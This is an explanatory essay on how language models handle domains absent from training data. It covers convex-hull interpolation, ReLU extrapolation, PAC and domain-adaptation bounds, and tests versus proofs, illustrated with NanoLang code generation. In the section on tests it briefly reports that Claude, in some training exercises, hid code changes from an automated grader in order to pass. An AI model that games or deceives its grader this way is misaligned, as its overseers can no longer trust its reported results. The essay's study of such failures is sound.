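# Learned interpolation and guaranteed correctness in domains without training data

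## Vectors, training data and the meaning of a guarantee

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Software repeatedly picks a word and appends it to produce answers, essays, computer code and mathematical arguments. Developers fit the network to a very large collection of existing text, so its predictions follow what people have already written. Researchers often describe this method as interpolation, or filling gaps between known examples, and disagree about how far to trust it where there are no such examples. In mathematics and programming, an answer can look right in every line and still be wrong, but these are also fields where a proof can sometimes establish whether it is correct.

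Writing a program in a brand-new programming language is a convenient test case. In January 2026 Jordan Hubbard, a co-founder of the FreeBSD operating system, released NanoLang, which he designed for language models to write. Willison (2026) gave the project's guide for language models to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for a command-line program that draws the Mandelbrot set, a well-known fractal. The compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, rejected the program. Willison then ran the coding tool Claude Code inside a copy of the NanoLang project, where the model could read the compiler's error messages and a folder of example programs. This time the program worked. This was one informal trial, and because the model had access to the error messages and the examples together, it is impossible to tell which of them led to the success.

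NanoLang was probably absent from the model's training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of that data, and Neward, who keeps an online catalogue of programming languages, first saw NanoLang in September 2025. This inference is based only on those two dates, which are about a month apart.

### From prompt to program

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words get one token each, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. A NanoLang program needs no new tokens because its keywords (`fn`, `let`, `shadow`) consist of familiar pieces, and only the arrangement of those pieces is new.

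The network then turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, called an embedding or representation. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the standard design, each layer adds a correction, replacing the vector x at some position with x + F(x, context), where F is a function fixed by training. Part of that correction is a weighted average of vectors computed from the other tokens in view. This is how a guide placed in the prompt can influence the code that follows, even though the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the company trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

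From the last vector the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token t | context) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the computation. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all" is added. The chance of producing "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A program of a thousand tokens takes a thousand draws, and an early mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it. Because the exponential function is never zero, every string, including every faulty program, has some probability unless the operator cuts off unlikely tokens.

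### What training rewards

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer shows the network real text and penalises it by −log P(actual next token). If the network gave that token a probability of 0.44, the penalty is 0.82; if it gave 0.08, the penalty is 2.53. The penalty depends only on that probability, so learning to predict a widely repeated falsehood lowers it just as well as learning to predict a widely repeated fact. Jurafsky and Martin explain that questions still get correct answers because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers, which makes "Charles" and then "Darwin" the probable continuation of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*.

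Theorists model the training text as a sample from a training distribution, a probability distribution over possible documents, and pretraining as an attempt to match that distribution. A model that perfectly matched an error-free distribution would make no errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that a perfect match would require a prohibitive amount of data, and argue that ordinary pretraining produces plausible falsehoods (hallucinations) even from error-free text. They attribute these errors to fitting a distribution, whether or not the model generates text one word at a time.

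So pretraining contains no separate test of truth, though later stages can contain something closer to one. DeepSeek's engineers trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, using rewards tied to success criteria for each field, and then merged the specialists into a single model. Such rewards can make correct answers more probable on the kinds of task that the developer graded, but they do not check the answer to a later request. Anthropic (2026) tested its models on factual questions in 41 subjects without letting them look anything up. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, and gave more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones.

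### Three meanings of interpolation

In a comment that Willison (2024) reposted, the AI researcher François Chollet called language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" and said they worked "via memorization and interpolation". He was describing the models of early 2024, but people still use the phrase, and they can mean quite different things by it.

In geometry, a new point interpolates the data if it lies in their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ with non-negative weights that sum to one. For the numbers 2 and 10, the hull is everything from 2 to 10. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. This condition concerns the position of the input and becomes much harder to satisfy as the number of coordinates grows.

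Statisticians also say that a function interpolates when it fits the training data exactly, so that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example. Take the examples (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The function f(x) = x² passes through all three, and so does g(x) = x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2). At x = 3, outside the hull, f gives 9 and g gives 15. At x = 1.5, inside the hull, f gives 2.25 and g gives 1.875. If the true rule is squaring, f is right at both points and g is wrong at both. An answer is therefore correct when the function that training selected agrees with the true rule at that input, whether the input lies inside or outside the hull.

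The third, looser meaning concerns what happens inside the network. Cojean, Martin and Galuscakova (2025), in *Beyond Interpolation*, write that language models can answer novel prompts by interpolating "between learned data points in a continuous vector space". On this view, the model blends patterns whose vectors lie close together, so a NanoLang loop would be something between a C loop and a Rust loop. This is plausible for NanoLang, which Willison called a mix of C, Lisp and Rust. But it is hard to test until someone specifies which layer's vectors are meant and how close they must be, and closeness between vectors doesn't guarantee that the blend follows the new language's rules.

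### How a domain can lack training data

"Outside the training data" covers several situations, and a model may cope with one and fail in another.

New facts are the clearest case. Neward lists version 3.3.7 of NanoLang under April 2026. A model with data up to August 2025, however capable, could not have worked that out, because nothing in the earlier text determines it. The user has to supply the fact or the model has to look it up.

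A model has more to draw on when something new combines parts it already knows. Two months before he tried NanoLang, Willison (2025) guessed that most new languages are so similar to old ones that a few thousand tokens would be enough to explain the differences. Someone who has written loops, conditionals and functions in five languages already knows most of what a sixth requires, and the same may be true of a model.

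Length is a separate difficulty, because a program can be far longer than the examples even when every construction in it is familiar. If each step is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, then a hundred steps all succeed with probability 0.37, and a thousand with probability of about 0.00004. Real errors are not independent, and a model that rereads and repairs its work can do better than this, but the calculation shows why success on short programs does not by itself imply success on long ones.

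In Willison's first attempt, the prompt contained the rules of a new formal system, so the model in principle had everything it needed. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a set of programming problems in deliberately strange languages, also puts reference documentation in the prompt. An agent can also look up the rules itself. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that browses the table of contents of a language's manual, opens or searches sections, and runs small pieces of code to check whether it has understood them correctly.

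Without examples or rules for a domain, a model can only guess from its resemblance to what it has seen. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a case close to this, using Form, a language for symbolic algebra. Without documentation, no model produced a syntactically valid program for any of 100 tasks that depend on Form's own idioms. On 32 self-contained problems closer to generic symbolic programming, the best model, GLM-5.3, still completed 46.9 per cent. The missing data mattered less where tasks had more in common with better-known languages. The researchers conclude from the near-zero scores that Form hardly appears in the training data. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since a model can also fail at things it has seen.

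Outsiders can rarely confirm that a model's training data excluded a particular language. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) uses two young languages, Gleam and MoonBit, and reports that neither is among the 92 languages that one model's documentation listed as supported or the 358 that a later one listed. The paper concedes that such lists are not evidence of what the training text contained. Claims that a model has succeeded "without training data" usually carry this uncertainty.

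### Three grades of assurance

A statistical guarantee is a proved bound on how often errors occur over inputs from a stated distribution. Suppose a tester draws 100 NanoLang requests at random from a fixed pool, grades the model's programs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3 per cent. The tester can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on at most about 3 per cent of requests from that pool. This holds even if the model never trained on NanoLang, but it requires a fair sample and reliable grading. The bound applies only to that pool, so a good record on Python requests implies nothing about NanoLang. Willison also cannot use the bound to determine whether his fractal program is one of the failures.

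Tests check the particular program. NanoLang's compiler rejects any ordinary function that lacks a block of tests, and *Chapter 20* of the language's manual illustrates the rule with `clamp(value, lo, hi)`, which should return `lo` if the value is below `lo`, `hi` if it is above `hi`, and otherwise the value itself. Its five tests all use the range 0 to 10, with the inputs 5, −3, 15, 0 and 10. A faulty version that returns `lo` for anything at or below `lo`, `hi` for anything at or above `hi`, and 5 for everything in between would pass all five tests, but it would return 5 when the input is 7.

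The manual also describes property tests, which check a general claim on random inputs. It wrongly calls them "exhaustive". Its example for absolute values draws only 100 integers from a range of 2,001. If the draws are uniform, a function that fails at exactly one integer in that range passes the test with a probability of about 95 per cent. More draws would not expose the faulty `clamp`, because the manual checks only that the result lies between 0 and 10, and the faulty version satisfies this for every integer.

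A program can also meet a test requirement without testing anything. Neward's sample NanoLang program gives its main function the test `assert true`, which satisfies the compiler but checks nothing. *EsoLang-Bench* prevents this by running each program on six inputs hidden from the model and comparing the output byte for byte, though the result still covers only those six inputs. When a developer trains a model against an automated grader, the model can pass without being correct. Anthropic reports that in some training exercises Claude hid changes to code from the grader to pass.

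A proof of correctness covers every input. It needs a specification, a formal statement of what the output must satisfy. For `clamp`, the specification has three clauses, one for values below the range, one for values above it and one for values inside it, and the proof checks the code against each. The faulty version fails the third clause because 5 does not equal every value between 0 and 10. Writing the specification also exposes an assumption the tests left unstated, that `lo` is no greater than `hi`. With `lo` = 10 and `hi` = 0, the manual's code turns 5 into 10, which is above the upper limit.

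The fractal is harder to specify. A point c belongs to the Mandelbrot set if the sequence that starts at 0 and repeatedly replaces z with z² + c stays bounded. No program can run that sequence for ever, so a provable specification might require the program to print, for each point on a stated grid, the first step at which |z| exceeds 2, up to a stated step limit and in the machine's rounded arithmetic. Willison's one-line request specified neither the grid nor the step limit, so someone has to choose them, and a proof holds only for that choice.

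NanoLang comes with proofs about its core language, but they don't guarantee that a program draws the right picture. Neward counts 193 theorems, which Hubbard's project checks with Coq, a proof assistant (a program that verifies formal proofs step by step). They establish, for instance, that a program written in the core language has only one possible result. They don't cover several features of the full language or the translation to machine targets.

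Willison's two attempts raise two questions that we need evidence to answer. In the first attempt, the model worked alone, so the question is what its training guarantees about an answer, both for requests that resemble the training data and for each kind of request that does not. In the second, the model worked with a compiler that could reject its output, so the question is what a checker's acceptance guarantees when the generator guarantees nothing, and how often such a generator produces output that the checker accepts.

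## Geometric evidence on whether new inputs lie between training examples

Suppose a training set consists of the three points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their convex hull is the triangle with those corners. The point (1, 1) lies inside because it equals half of the first point plus a quarter of each of the others. The point (3, 3) lies outside because the line x + y = 5 separates it from all three training points. With more coordinates, a hyperplane replaces the line. A point is outside the hull exactly when some hyperplane separates it from every training point, so a computer can check any image or vector.

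### The hull in high dimensions

A point in the convex hull of the training data must lie within the data's range on every coordinate. If 99 training points and one new point come from the same distribution, with independent continuous coordinates, the new point has a 0.02 probability of being the largest or smallest of the 100 points on any one coordinate. It therefore stays within range on that coordinate with probability 0.98, and on 100 coordinates with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The hull is much smaller than the box these ranges define, because a point in the hull must also lie within the data's range along every diagonal direction.

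*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the convex hull of N training points tends to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d. This threshold is about 51 points at d = 20, 1.1 × 10¹³ at d = 100, and 3 × 10¹⁴⁷ at d = 1,000. DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens would exceed the threshold at d = 100, but a language model's vectors have thousands of coordinates. These figures only indicate the scale of the problem, because real data is not uniform in a ball and the theorem describes a limit.

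Photographs fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, but such structure does not necessarily make new inputs more likely to fall inside the hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues simulated points on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and the number of training points needed still grew exponentially with the number of those dimensions. An arc of a circle shows why. On the circle of radius 1 around the origin, the hull of the training points (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the straight chord between them, and the point halfway along the arc, (0.71, 0.71), lies outside it. Adding more training points on the arc shortens the chords, but every new point on the arc still falls outside the hull. The number of training points needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, however few numbers it takes to describe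 a position on the curve.

The researchers then tested three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour pictures) and ImageNet (larger photographs). As they included more pixels, the share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially and became negligible long before they included the whole image. They also passed the images through a network trained on ImageNet, which turns each image into a vector of 512 numbers, and kept a random 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers.

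| Share of test images inside the training hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A point inside the hull on all 512 coordinates is also inside it on any 30 of them, so the share inside the hull cannot be higher for the complete vectors. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that deployed models extrapolate almost all the time, and that extrapolation in this sense is a poor guide to accuracy because the models perform well anyway. A hull test is also not a useful warning that an input is unfamiliar. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), on models that predict the behaviour of atoms, notes that the test classifies most points in high dimensions as out of distribution.

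### How far outside, and in which space

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured the distance from each test image to the convex hull of the training set, which is the set of all weighted averages of training images. Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the hull, but fairly close to it. The most distant CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 units from a hull 13,621 units across, while two training images were on average 4,838 units apart. When he shuffled the pixels at random, the distances became orders of magnitude larger. The gap was still more than noise, because moving an image onto the hull visibly altered the object in it. The test images also lay outside the hull when each image was represented by the 64 numbers a trained network computes just before classification. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation, and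 distinguishes it from asking a model trained on shoes to find tumours in scans.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that even a late layer is the wrong space in which to test for interpolation. He trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took the output of the last hidden layer, which is 128 numbers. He then trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses those 128 numbers into fewer and reconstructs them. If the original network classifies just as well from the reconstruction, the compressed version has kept what the classification needs. Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four. In these smaller spaces, the vast majority of test images lay inside the training hull.

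This is consistent with the earlier measurements, because the same point can be inside the hull in one description and outside it in another. If points on the arc are described by their angle, the training points are at 0° and 90°, and the new point at 45° is between them. The width of the bottleneck also matters. With 16 numbers, only about half of the test images were inside the hull.

That even split let Bonnasse-Gahot compare two predictors of whether the network would classify an image correctly. Distance to the nearest training example was the stronger predictor, while hull membership was unreliable. The network was likely to be right about images close to a training example even if they were outside the hull, and more likely to be wrong about images far from any example even if they were inside it. The pattern failed for some distance measures with one simple network that did poorly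 on CIFAR-10.

This is good evidence that proximity matters more than the hull, but the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they do not represent a new domain. Bonnasse-Gahot also measured distance in or beneath a late layer, where the network has already sorted images largely by class. Closeness there depends partly on how the network classifies an image, so an image it confidently misclassifies can also lie close to training examples.

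### Interpolation on a learned manifold

Chollet's claim that language models work by interpolation is based on the manifold hypothesis rather than the hull. *Fundamentals of machine learning*, the publisher Manning's summary of a chapter in Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, explains the hypothesis that natural data such as images, speech and text lies on a smooth, connected surface of few dimensions, the manifold, within the much larger space of possible inputs. Training fits a smooth function that approximates this surface, and the model handles a new input by interpolating between nearby examples on the surface.

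Averaging the pixels of two handwritten digits usually gives something that is not a digit, whereas a path along the manifold gradually changes one digit into the other. Similarly, the plain average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is off the circle, while the halfway point along the arc is on it. The same prediction can therefore be interpolation by Chollet's definition and extrapolation by Balestriero's. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both descriptions probably fit most predictions.

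Chollet's account can be tested because it implies that models handle only inputs very close to those they were trained on. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a network learned only the digits 0 to 4. The researchers described each image by its tangent features, which record how the network's output would change if each parameter were adjusted slightly. On these features, the digits 0 to 4 formed separate clusters, while 5 to 9 remained mixed together. Even 7, which resembles the trained digit 1, formed no cluster of its own. Accuracy also rose with similarity to the training data. The result fits Chollet's account, though nothing in its training required the network to tell a 7 from a 9.

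The smoothness assumption is harder to defend for program code and proofs. The loop conditions `i < n` and `i <= n` differ by one character, but in many languages the second makes a loop read past the end of a list. A network's vectors can vary smoothly between the two, but the text it produces has to be one or the other because no program lies halfway between them.

### Extrapolation directed by the prompt

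Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, propose a different account of language models, which they call context-directed extrapolation from training-data priors. On this view, training gives the model many tendencies, or priors, and the prompt selects which of them apply. They gave Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict text, the sums "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" and it continued with 12. The model had to infer from two examples that the task was to add the numbers and then add one. In other work they cite, models given one definition of an invented phrase, "winking at pringles" (to indulge in frivolity), correctly interpreted new uses of it.

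They also argue that this ability remains tied to the training data. Models can continue a repeated pattern of random tokens, which they cannot have memorised, but do it less well when the tokens are rare in the training text. Models from 2024 and earlier also lost accuracy when a familiar task changed slightly, such as when arithmetic moved from base ten to base nine. Current models may not fail in this way, so these results are mainly historical evidence for the account.

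Bonial and colleagues' account is similar to Chollet's, despite the different names. Both expect performance to fall where the training data offers little that is relevant, and the modified addition could be either a blend of familiar patterns or an extrapolation from them. Bonial and colleagues put more weight on the prompt. They say it would count against their account if a model applied its knowledge successfully even when the test ruled out any help from training priors. Such a test is hard to run, because almost any success draws on some prior, if only a knowledge of English. They also limit the account to models working from text alone, without tools, so it covers Willison's first attempt at a NanoLang program but not his second, in which the model could run the compiler.

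### What a network computes far from its data

With simple networks, researchers can say more precisely what happens outside the training range. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. With one input and one hidden layer, such a network computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ) + c

Each term bends once, at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ. Beyond the last bend, every term is either zero or a straight line, so their sum is a straight line.

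This argument does not show how far out the network's predictions become linear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that in very wide two-layer networks trained in tiny steps, the slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, and the deviation shrinks like 1/t at distance t. They also trained ordinary networks on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each, they followed 5,000 random directions out of the training region and fitted a straight line to the predictions along each direction. More than 96 per cent of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means the predictions are perfectly straight. This R² does not measure whether the predictions are correct.

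If a network fits x² between −1 and 1 with straight pieces that meet the curve at every multiple of 0.1, its error inside that interval never exceeds 0.0025. The last piece runs from (0.9, 0.81) to (1, 1) and continues beyond the interval with the same slope of 1.9. The network therefore predicts 2.9 instead of 4 at x = 2, and 18.1 instead of 100 at x = 10. Halving the length of the pieces cuts the largest error inside the interval to a quarter, but only raises the prediction at x = 10 to 18.55. Even a perfect fit inside the interval would have a slope of 2 at the edge and predict 19.

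More data from the same interval therefore hardly helps outside it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a trained network. Extra data barely changed the number of pieces but improved their placement, which cut the error inside the training region by almost a factor of ten. The outermost pieces still extended indefinitely into regions where no data constrained them.

Linear extrapolation is correct when the true rule is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the same idealised setting, a ReLU network converges to a linear rule everywhere if the training data covers every direction from the origin. When they held one input fixed during training, the error outside the training range was much larger. Two-layer networks that used x² in place of ReLU extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not. They also trained networks to find the largest number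 of connections at any node in a graph. A network that took a maximum over the nodes succeeded on graphs of 50 to 100 nodes after training on graphs of 20 to 30. They proved that the usual design, which sums over the nodes, cannot do this in general. In each success, the network's built-in form matched the rule, and choosing that form takes some knowledge of the rule.

Language models normally use layer normalisation, which rescales a vector of internal values to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalisation keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the data. In the paper's small experiments, plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of networks with layer normalisation soon flattened out. Neither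 continuation can follow x², and the flat one is also wrong for a linear function, which the plain network continues correctly. The bound is useful for a machine that must not receive an extreme command, but it limits only the size of an error.

### Distance measures for language models

These results do not carry over directly to language models, which receive the number 10 as a token, not as a position on a line. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), researchers gave a language model two points on a bell-shaped curve and asked for values far outside the range of those points. In all three cases the model predicted values close to zero, as the curve's formula requires, instead of continuing the local trend. It may have used the general shape of such curves, which mathematical texts often describe. But zero is also an easy default, so the bell-curve result alone is weak evidence that the model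 had the right form for the curve.

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) nevertheless predicts that language models will fail catastrophically when asked for scientific data with combinations of parameters outside the convex hull of their training examples. It argues that fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) only enlarges the hull. Its evidence includes an experiment on a diode-clamped short circuit, in which a model failed badly in the nonlinear regime. The claim can't be true in general, since image networks correctly classify most test images that lie outside the hull, and Xu's networks extrapolate linear functions far beyond it. It is more reasonable when a task has only a few physical parameters and a strongly curved law, as the x² example shows. Even then, applying it would require knowing which combinations the training text contained.

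Measuring distance from the training data avoids the sharp boundary. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines extrapolation uncertainty as the worst performance, among models that fit the training support perfectly, on any sequence within a distance δ of that support. It is zero at δ = 0 and never decreases as δ increases. Bounds on error under distribution shift use a related idea, the distance between whole distributions. The definition makes "far from the data" precise, but its value depends on the choice of distance. For example, if distance is the number of changed tokens, a correct loop and a faulty one can be very close because they may differ by one token.

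### Why closeness does not imply correctness

Closeness to training examples can be a very poor guide to the correct answer, as the parity task shows. The task is to decide whether a string of 12 zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Suppose a model trains on all 4,096 such strings except one. Each string is a corner of a 12-dimensional cube, so the missing string lies outside the convex hull of the rest. It is also as close to the training data as a new string can be, because changing any one of its digits gives a training example. A model that counts the ones will classify it correctly, but a model that copies the answer of its nearest neighbours will not, because all 12 of them have the opposite parity.

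If a representation placed strings with the same parity close together, the missing string would sit among examples with the right answer, and copying a neighbour's answer would work. But the network must compute the string's parity to place it there, so this works only if the network computes parity correctly for a string it has never seen. Researchers can examine this directly in small networks, such as those trained on modular addition.

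Almost every test image therefore lies outside the convex hull of the training images, both in pixel space and in a typical hidden layer, so the claim that a neural network "only interpolates" is false in those spaces. It is mostly true of the same images in the small latent spaces that Bonnasse-Gahot found. For language models, the claim still lacks a specified space and distance measure. Interpolation in any of these senses does not imply that the network's answer is correct.

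## What learning theory guarantees with and without data from the domain

Learning theorists study error rates, because an input's position relative to the training data does not determine whether the answer is right. They assume that the training examples are independent and that the learner picks one rule from a fixed set of candidates H, the hypothesis class. They then prove a limit on how often that rule can be wrong on new examples from the training distribution.

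### How many examples are enough

The simplest case has a finite H that contains the right rule, and a learner that returns some rule fitting every training example. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the standard proof. A rule with an error rate above ε answers one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all n examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). H contains at most |H| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

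n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, the learner's rule has an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose each rule is a program of 100 bits, so |H| = 2¹⁰⁰, and take ε = δ = 0.01. The formula gives (69.3 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 7,400 examples. That is very few for a choice among 10³⁰ programs, because the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each further bit adds just 69. If no program in H is exactly right, Zhao's bound requires about 373,000 examples to bring every program's error on the sample within one percentage point of its true error rate.

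Like the bound from 100 NanoLang requests, this one limits the average error rate but doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct. A request that makes up one in a thousand draws could get a wrong answer every time. This is true even inside the training distribution, where Kalai and colleagues also prove lower bounds on a language model's error rate.

### The same bound for large networks

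A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so the networks of a given design also form a finite class. If each of the 1.6 trillion parameters in DeepSeek's larger model took 16 bits, the formula would require about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ examples for an error rate of 1 per cent. The company's 33 trillion training tokens are less than a fiftieth of that. Tokens from the same document are also not independent, and no language model predicts all of its training text correctly.

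The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a finer measure of a class of rules than the number of rules in it. It is the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Straight lines can split three suitably placed points on a page in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. A class is learnable from every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For networks of simple on-off units with p parameters, the VC dimension grows no faster than p log p. As Zhao points out, the resulting bound becomes informative only when the number of examples is at least comparable to the number of parameters. Many networks have far more parameters than examples and can fit arbitrary labels, yet predict natural data well.

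The classical bounds hold for large networks but are nearly uninformative, because they cover every rule the network could express, regardless of which one training selects. Theorists get sharper results by using more information about the selected rule. If an engineer can compress a trained network into a short description, in a code fixed before training, the length of that description can replace ln|H|. A network much simpler than its parameter count suggests may then have a useful bound, but still only for inputs from the training distribution.

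### Why examples from elsewhere cannot settle the answer

Programming languages round the result of whole-number division differently. In C, −7 divided by 2 gives −3 because C rounds towards zero, while Python's `//` operator rounds down and gives −4. Both give 3 for 7 divided by 2, so training examples without negative numbers give a learner no evidence about which convention applies.

This is an instance of a general impossibility. Let A be a region of inputs that has probability zero in training, and let f and g be two rules that agree outside A and differ everywhere inside it. Training examples with answers from f have exactly the same distribution as examples with answers from g, so a learner behaves identically in both cases. Call the rule it returns h. At every input in A, h disagrees with f, with g or with both. If A has probability T(A) in the domain where people use the rule, then

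error of h when f is right + error of h when g is right ≥ T(A)

At least one of the two errors is therefore T(A)/2 or more. For a learner that makes random choices, the same inequality holds for the average errors.

If half of all division requests have a negative quotient that is not a whole number, every learner has an error rate of at least 25 per cent under one of the two conventions. Tossing a coin for each such request gives an average error rate of 25 per cent under both. Always rounding towards zero gives no errors in C and 50 per cent in Python. More non-negative examples, a larger network or a better training algorithm would not lower the 25 per cent minimum, because the proof holds for any number of such examples, any network and any algorithm. A list of the new requests without their answers would not lower it either, because the list is the same under both conventions.

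The proof rules out a guarantee, but a learner may still favour the right convention by luck or by design. A language model's training text may also describe how various languages round, and one sentence from a manual in the prompt is enough to distinguish f from g. For a language model, A contains only the questions that neither its training text nor its prompt answers, such as what changed in a version of NanoLang released after training.

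The no-free-lunch theorem rests on a similar argument, but with all possible rules instead of two. If 1,000 inputs have yes-or-no answers and all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ answer patterns are equally likely, the answers a learner hasn't seen are fair coin tosses, whatever examples it has received. Its average error on them is therefore exactly one half. Zhao uses this reasoning to explain why no learner can handle a class with infinite VC dimension on every distribution.

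In that setting, training and test inputs come from the same distribution, and more data eventually helps. After 1,000 random draws, about 37 per cent of the inputs are still missing on average, and after 5,000 draws, less than 1 per cent are. More data never shrinks region A. The no-free-lunch theorem is also open to the objection that real rules look nothing like random answer patterns. That objection is weaker against the argument about A, because the argument needs only two plausible rules, and both rounding conventions are in everyday use.

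### A bound for a changed domain

Most changes of domain are less extreme, and theorists of domain adaptation try to bound the damage. They call the domain with labelled examples the source S and the new domain the target T. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, present a bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving aside the extra terms for estimating from finite samples, it is

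ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

The term ε_S(h) is the error rate of rule h in the source, which a developer can estimate from labelled examples. The divergence d_HΔH is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H achieves, and h* is the rule that achieves it.

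The bound follows from three observations. On a target input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or h differs from h*. The probability that h and h* differ changes by at most ½ d_HΔH between the domains. In the source domain, h and h* can differ only where at least one is wrong, which has probability at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the formula.

Ben-David and colleagues stated the bound for yes-or-no answers, but the same steps work for division. Let H contain only the two rounding conventions. They agree on all the non-negative source examples and differ on half of the target requests, so ½ d_HΔH is 0.5. One of them is right in both domains, so λ is 0. A rule that fits the source perfectly therefore has a target error of at most 50 per cent, which is exactly the error of the wrong convention.

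If rounding down is removed from H, only one rule remains, so the divergence is 0. λ is then 0 if the target uses C's convention and 0.5 if it uses Python's. The source examples and the unanswered target requests are identical in both cases, so a developer can't use them to tell which value is right. Estimating λ requires some correct answers from the target.

A developer can estimate the divergence without such answers by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier separates them, the larger the estimated divergence. The estimate depends on H. Redko and colleagues show two mixed samples that a linear classifier cannot separate but a nonlinear one largely can. Neural networks can easily recognise NanoLang code by keywords such as `shadow`. For a class as flexible as neural networks, ½ d_HΔH could be close to its maximum of 1, and the bound would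 then not rule out every answer being wrong.

### Assumptions that are not enough

Under covariate shift, the inputs change between source and target, but the right answer to any given input stays the same. In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues proved that this condition does not guarantee success, even when combined with a small divergence alone or a small λ alone. For broad kinds of hypothesis class, and for any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, they constructed cases in which the learner is wrong on at least half of the target with probability at least one half. By the bound above, a small divergence and a small λ together are sufficient, with or without covariate shift.

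A small version of one of their examples also bears on interpolation. The source inputs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, and so on up to 0.99, all with the answer 0. The target inputs are 0.02, 0.04, and so on up to 0.98, all with the answer 1. H contains threshold rules, which answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. No input occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds trivially, and thresholds barely distinguish the two sets of inputs, so the divergence is tiny. Each domain also has a threshold that fits it perfectly. But a threshold that fits the source gets every target input wrong, even though each one lies midway between two training inputs. This can happen despite the tiny divergence because λ is close to 1.

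Unlabelled target inputs help in some cases. For example, three points in a row might have the right answers 1, 0 and 1 and be equally common in the source, while the target contains only the middle point and one of the outer ones. A rule with a single straight boundary can classify the middle point and either outer point correctly, but not all three. In 2012 Ben-David and colleagues proved that a learner restricted to such rules cannot succeed from source data alone, however much it has. A few target inputs would show which outer point matters. The inputs are enough because the source already contains correct answers for every point in the target.

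### What restores a guarantee

Without such overlap, the guarantee requires assuming that any two rules in H that agree on the training distribution also agree on the target.

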